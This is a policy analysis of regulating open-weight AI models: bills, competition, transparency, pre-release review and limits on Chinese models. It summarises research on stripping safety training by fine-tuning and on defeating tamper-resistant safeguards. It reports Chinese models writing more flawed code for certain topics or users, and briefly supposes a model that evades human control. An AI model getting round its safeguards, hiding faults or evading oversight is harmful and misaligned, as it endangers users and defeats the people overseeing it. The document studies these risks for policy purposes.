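The bill's definition of catastrophic risk has a similar effect. A model's help with a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon counts only if it is "assistance that is not publicly available". Suppose a closed model can help build a cyber weapon, and five months later an open-weight model can too. The closed model's developer could then argue that its model no longer poses this kind of catastrophic risk, because anyone can download a model that gives the same help.

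Another clause supports the opposite reading. It excludes information from the definition if people can find it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model), such as a textbook. The drafters seem to have meant that information should not be excluded just because another model provides it. But this clause concerns "information", while the earlier one concerns "assistance", which could include writing and testing an exploit. A court could read the two together and refuse to count open-weight models as public availability, or it could apply each as written.

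SB 53 has the same exclusion for information but does not limit assistance to what is "not publicly available". Congress could settle the question by adding "from a source other than a foundation model" to the clause on assistance.

Even on the reading that favours developers, the damage would be limited. An open release would excuse closed models of about the same ability, but a company's newest model would usually still be several months ahead. The excuse would also cover only help with weapons, so a developer would still have to consider the risk that its model evades control or carries out cyberattacks with no meaningful human oversight.

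### Two arguments about competition

Closed developers can complain that an exemption is unfair. Two companies may sell equally capable models, but only one has to wait for a government review, pay for an assessor or refuse some customer requests. Chinese open-weight models stayed available while Fable was suspended and GPT-5.6 was in limited preview. A company that loses customers this way has less money for safety research and a reason to lobby against the rules.

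The size of the burden depends on the duty. GPT-5.5 costs $5.00 per million input tokens and DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.14, according to AI Central. If compliance raised OpenAI's costs by 1% and the company passed on the full increase, its price would rise to $5.05. Few customers already paying 36 times as much would leave over another five cents. They would have a much stronger reason to leave if they lost access altogether or if the model refused legitimate security work.

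Supporters of the exemption answer that uniform rules would entrench the largest companies, because compliance has fixed costs that a large company can spread over more business. Suppose a framework, an audit and the staff to manage them cost $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of spending for a developer that spends $10 billion a year on AI. It is 3% for one that just meets the FRONTIER Act's minimum for a large developer, $1 billion over three years. A start-up with $20 million could not afford it.

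Open weights also push prices down. According to the Manhattan Institute, hosts of the same open-weight model compete until the price approaches the cost of computing. If uniform rules led developers to stop publishing weights, companies with closed models could charge more. Some of those companies support strict rules, so legislators have reason to check whether a proposed duty reduces a danger or mainly removes a competitor.

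But fixed costs are an argument for exempting small developers, not open weights. CAISI put the market value of Z.ai, which publishes its models' weights, at about $65 billion in July 2026. A law could cover companies of that size and exempt universities and start-ups, however they release their models. A size threshold is less able to address the concern about prices, because large companies train most of the open-weight models that compete with the best closed ones. Whether those companies would stop publishing weights depends on what the law requires. A transparency report would be a small burden, but they might be unable to comply with a rule that safeguards must survive modification.

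## Extending the duties to open-weight releases

A developer that publishes weights can meet the duties that end before release, but most later duties require control it no longer has. The table covers the main duties of a closed frontier developer.

| Duty | Can an open-weight developer meet it? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish test results and a risk framework | Yes | Nothing specific to open weights |
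| Test before release, including altered versions | Yes, with difficulty | Nobody can try every alteration |
| Report incidents | Only those it hears of | People who run private copies may tell nobody |
| Secure the weights | Only before release | Anyone may copy them afterwards |
| Monitor users | No | Third-party hosts can monitor only their own customers |
| Withdraw the model | No | The developer can stop offering downloads, but existing copies keep working |

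*To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, a Mint article by writers from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that California's SB 1047 would have made open-source developers monitor and control what others did with their models. That overstates the bill, whose shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. The objection would be fair against a law that applied a closed developer's duties unchanged to open-weight developers.

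Testing altered versions is difficult, but OpenAI has done it. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, the company trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, then tested it. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" danger level. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they cover only what its researchers could achieve at the time. Someone with better training methods or tools may draw more dangerous capabilities from the same weights a year later.

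Incident reports will always be incomplete. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cite public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing computer defences, running on a DeepSeek model. If the model ran on the attacker's own machines, DeepSeek had no record of the attack. A law could make third-party hosts report the abuse they see, which would help with attackers who rent access but not those who run private copies.

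### What open-weight developers publish now

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale harm, such as helping with biological or cyber terrorism. Of the other four, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had published the weights of their leading models, while xAI's leading model was closed.

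The index covers only seven companies, too few to establish that open release causes poor reporting. The three that reported tests were also among the richest, and all three were based in the United States or Britain.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which academic researchers published in December 2025, covers a wider range of disclosures, including training data and computing power. It scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale, and the average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, came first with 95. But a developer can release a model openly and still explain very little about it. Meta and Mistral also published weights, yet Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

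Both studies are at least a year old, and some open-weight developers have since published more. Z.ai helped write a risk framework for open models, and Mistral reported how often Large 4 refuses to help with cyberattacks. The public would learn more from the results of tests with the safeguards removed than from refusal rates, and a law could require developers to publish a summary of those results.

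### Safeguards that survive modification

Most safeguards come from a small amount of training added after a model has already learned the dangerous knowledge. The House committees estimate that someone could remove them from Z.ai's latest open-weight model with a few thousand dollars of computing. Researchers have tried two main ways to make safeguards harder to remove.

The first is to simulate attacks during training, so that the model learns to keep its safeguards when someone retrains it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported that its method withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) tested this method and a similar one, and found that small changes to the attack could defeat the protection. A developer can therefore easily believe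 that a safeguard is stronger than it is.

The second way is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for an attacker to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered out text relevant to biological threats, which added less than 1% to training compute. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

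This result is encouraging, but the attack was small. By the usual approximation, it took:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

One of the chips used for Thomson could do that in about four hours at 40% of its peak speed. A determined attacker could obtain far more computing, though finding enough accurate text might be harder. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt, so a model with a search tool may regain some of what the filter removed.

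Filtering training data also works better for some dangers than others. A developer can leave out specialist virology texts and still have a good general model, but hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a model that cannot find flaws in software would be a worse coding assistant.

A law requiring safeguards that can't be removed would therefore effectively ban publishing the weights of the most capable models. Lawmakers could instead require developers to filter out the most dangerous biological material and disclose how much effort it took to undo their safeguards. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) urges the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Testing these methods on much larger models would be a good use of public money.

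### A trigger based on ability

Several of the best open-weight models were trained with too little computing power to meet the American or European thresholds. A law could instead apply to any developer whose model reaches a set level in tests of hacking or biology, regardless of how the developer trained or released it. The June executive order defines its covered models by ability, although officials then exempted open-weight models.

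Such a trigger would cover distilled models and most of the substitutes that matter for misuse. The House committees report that in September an American developer found Z.ai's newest model able to build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The finding came from a competitor, and Epoch AI measured a somewhat longer lag, but a model near that level would still need a review under a trigger based on hacking ability.

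The main objection is that developers cannot know whether the law binds them until someone has tested the model, so a start-up would have to pay for tests just to find out. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring a short screening test for models above a low computing threshold and imposing the full duties only on developers whose models score highly.

A screening threshold of 10²⁴ operations would correspond to about $440,000 to $930,000 of computing, on the assumptions used earlier for the university. It would exclude Thomson and most academic projects but include Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b, all of which Epoch AI puts at 4 × 10²⁴ operations or more.

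The total would have to include the computing used to train the original model. Otherwise, someone could make a strong model more dangerous without being screened. But then anyone who adjusted Kimi K2.5 to write in Welsh would also exceed the threshold. The law could let such people rely on the original developer's screening results unless their changes were likely to increase a dangerous ability.

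### An assessment before publication

No one can stop open weights from spreading once they are published, so some proposals would require a special assessment before a developer publishes the weights of a capable model. The requirement would apply even if the developer has already sold access to the model.

Someone assessing a closed model can accept some uncertainty, because the developer can correct a fault later. For an open release, the assessor should also test versions altered to do harm, compare the model with others people can already download, and check whether defenders have had time to prepare. Offering the model through an API first, as Mistral did with Large 4, would give the assessor evidence from real use.

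The American AI Security Act comes close to this. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before initial release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

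The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. In general, the developer could deploy the model only after it followed the agency's recommendations or the government missed its deadline. If the rules treat publishing weights as deployment, an American open-weight developer would wait up to two months. The requirement would be as hard to enforce against Moonshot as the FRONTIER Act's duties.

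The deadline protects developers from endless delay. If officials miss it with a closed model, they can keep testing and the developer can still fix what they find, but once the weights are published, officials can only warn people.

The objection to this kind of assessment is that it gives officials a strong reason to refuse approval. They would take the blame if a model they approved helped an attacker, while few people would notice the research or businesses lost to a refusal. Clear criteria and quick court review would help, and in the United States the First Amendment may require both.

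### Hubs and clouds that withhold failed models

MacCarthy would add a ban on models that fail their assessment. Hubs such as Hugging Face would have to stop offering the weights, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to stop running the models. This would be a considerable change, because hubs now set most of their own rules under American law.

The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers while criminals abroad downloaded the model anyway. MacCarthy replies that governments also ban guns and child sexual abuse images, although criminals break those laws. He argues that a banned model would move to the dark web, where ordinary companies and users would not want to go.

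The comparison with guns is weak, because every gun has to be made and delivered, while one copy of a model's weights can supply any number of people. MacCarthy is right that most businesses would obey a ban, but few of them would have used the model to attack anyone, so the ban would reduce ordinary use more than misuse.

The rule may be better applied to cloud companies, because the largest models need expensive hardware. Just holding Kimi K2 in memory takes at least 13 chips, which many small criminal groups would have to rent. Rented chips are therefore a chokepoint in Khawam's terms, unlike a downloadable file.

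A cloud company can easily stop selling API access to a named model, but finding the same model on a machine that a customer rents and controls is harder. The company could compare files with a list of digital fingerprints, but any change to a file changes its fingerprint, and people routinely compress weights before using them. More thorough checks would require inspecting customers' private data.

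MacCarthy accepts that American law is hard to apply to offshore facilities. Chinese developers can also publish on ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba, which American officials cannot order to remove a file.

### Limits on Chinese models

Governments can more easily control their own purchases. The House committees' 12 recommendations include a bar on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, such as power grids (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). According to Yeni Şafak, the committees also want to stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on Chinese models.

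These rules would bind agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators, all of which are within the jurisdiction of American courts. They would protect government data and systems from a model's hidden faults, but they would not stop an attacker from using the same model. For example, a purchasing ban in South Korea would not have prevented the attack on the country's banks.

There is some evidence of hidden faults. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 finding by the security company CrowdStrike that mentioning topics such as Tibet made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported on its tests of four Chinese coding models. Three of them produced code with more security flaws if the prompt described the user as working for the US government. The institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted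 by the Chinese state.

Uren finds the House committees vague about the risks. They warn that ordinary security tests may miss problems in Chinese models, and he replies that this is probably true of any AI system. His objection is strongest against a broad ban on business use. But an agency with secrets to protect can reasonably avoid a supplier legally required to cooperate with Chinese intelligence, even without proof of a backdoor.

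Enforcement depends on knowing which model is inside a product. An agency that bought Cursor's coding tool in March 2026 could not have learned from the launch announcement that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. The committees therefore recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. The list would help even without a ban, because customers could use it to check whether a newly discovered fault affects them.

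Cost is the other difficulty, because companies have little reason to give up cheap Chinese models unless they can get a comparable American one at a similar price. The committees want a national initiative to produce one, with public computing power, shared testing facilities, and federal agencies as early customers. They would also give its developers lawful access to American frontier models for training. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to fight that access, since it would amount to legal distillation of their products.

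### An antitrust exchange

The Manhattan Institute proposes that developers of closed models also supply American open-weight models. These companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust claims so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. Under the proposal, a developer that used this protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

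The exchange could produce American open-weight models with test results that customers could compare, and a schedule would let customers plan. It would not put any duty on Z.ai or Moonshot, or on American developers that did not want antitrust relief.

The institute concedes that the releases would have to fall within a narrow range: good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that they threatened the companies' intellectual property. If the best Chinese open-weight model is six months behind the frontier, an American release nine months behind would have to compete on something other than ability. A release three months behind would beat the Chinese model but would also give attackers a better model than they already had.

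American releases could compete on security or licence terms instead. In CAISI's 2025 tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. Only 29% of American releases above 20 billion parameters had a standard permissive licence (Apache 2.0 or MIT), compared with 81% of Chinese ones. A developer could change a model's licence without making the model more dangerous.

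The proposal's weakest point is that a developer would want a lenient evaluator if it could lose its antitrust protection by missing a scheduled release. The government could reduce this incentive by choosing the evaluator and letting a developer keep its protection if its model failed the evaluation. Congress would also have to define the permitted cooperation narrowly, because companies that meet to discuss theft could use the same meetings to discuss prices.

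### Agreement with China

The most capable open-weight models mostly come from China, so an agreement with the Chinese government could cover developers that American law cannot. MacCarthy thinks cooperation is feasible if the common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical". He points out that the two countries' police already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. His plan to make American safety rules a condition of market access would give China a reason to agree.

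Open weights make part of such an agreement unusually easy to check. Each government could promise that its developers would not publish models above an agreed level of ability in biology or hacking. Each would test its own developers' models, and once a model was public, the other government could download it and repeat the tests. Neither side would have to hand over an unreleased model. But this check would reveal a violation only after it had happened, and it would not detect a developer that secretly passed weights to someone else.

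China has reasons both to oppose and to accept limits on open-weight releases. According to the House committees, its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Limits on releases would make that harder to achieve. The committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it does, it might lose little from a limit on publishing them.

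In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios. Neither commits either country to testing models or withholding weights. An agreement between the two countries would also not cover developers elsewhere, such as Mistral, unless their governments joined.

### American measures in December 2026

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act is mainly a bill to promote American open models. Its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), says the Commerce Department would identify barriers to using them and assess models from foreign adversaries for censorship, data security, safeguards against misuse, and help with biological and other weapons. The department would publish these assessments. By his description, it would also compare American open models with foreign ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance, but it would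 be required to assess the risks of only the foreign ones.

A House subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September, five days after its introduction. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still in committee.

The executive branch has moved faster on federal purchasing. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order covers only what agencies use, so DeepSeek can still publish weights and American companies can still download them. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wants his No Adversarial AI Act to extend the ban to all models from foreign adversaries.

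| Measure | Effect on open-weight models | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order | Bars DeepSeek from federal civilian systems | Announced by 19 October |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Would bar all foreign adversaries' models from federal systems | Not passed by 19 October |
| China FIREWALL Act | Would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices, and agency purchases of software that relies on them | Introduced 1 October; referred to committee |
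| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Would promote American open models and assess foreign ones | Passed by subcommittee on 1 September |
| American AI Security Act | Would require review of covered models before release | Introduced 10 November; referred to committees |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Would act against foreign extraction of closed American models | Approved by committee on 22 April |
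| Commerce Department chip rule | Restricts computing for companies with Chinese headquarters | In force since 19 November |

Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) records the committee vote on H.R. 8283, the anti-distillation bill. Like the other bills, H.R. 8283 will lapse in early January unless both houses pass it first.

The chip rule is the only one of these measures in force that could slow the training of new Chinese models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Chinese developers had been able to rent such chips abroad. The rule does not affect models they have already published.

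The government has also been willing to let China buy chips. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, including 75,000 for Alibaba, which makes Qwen. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 to China. Members of both parties want stricter limits in the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently end sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese customers and stop them from renting the chips remotely.
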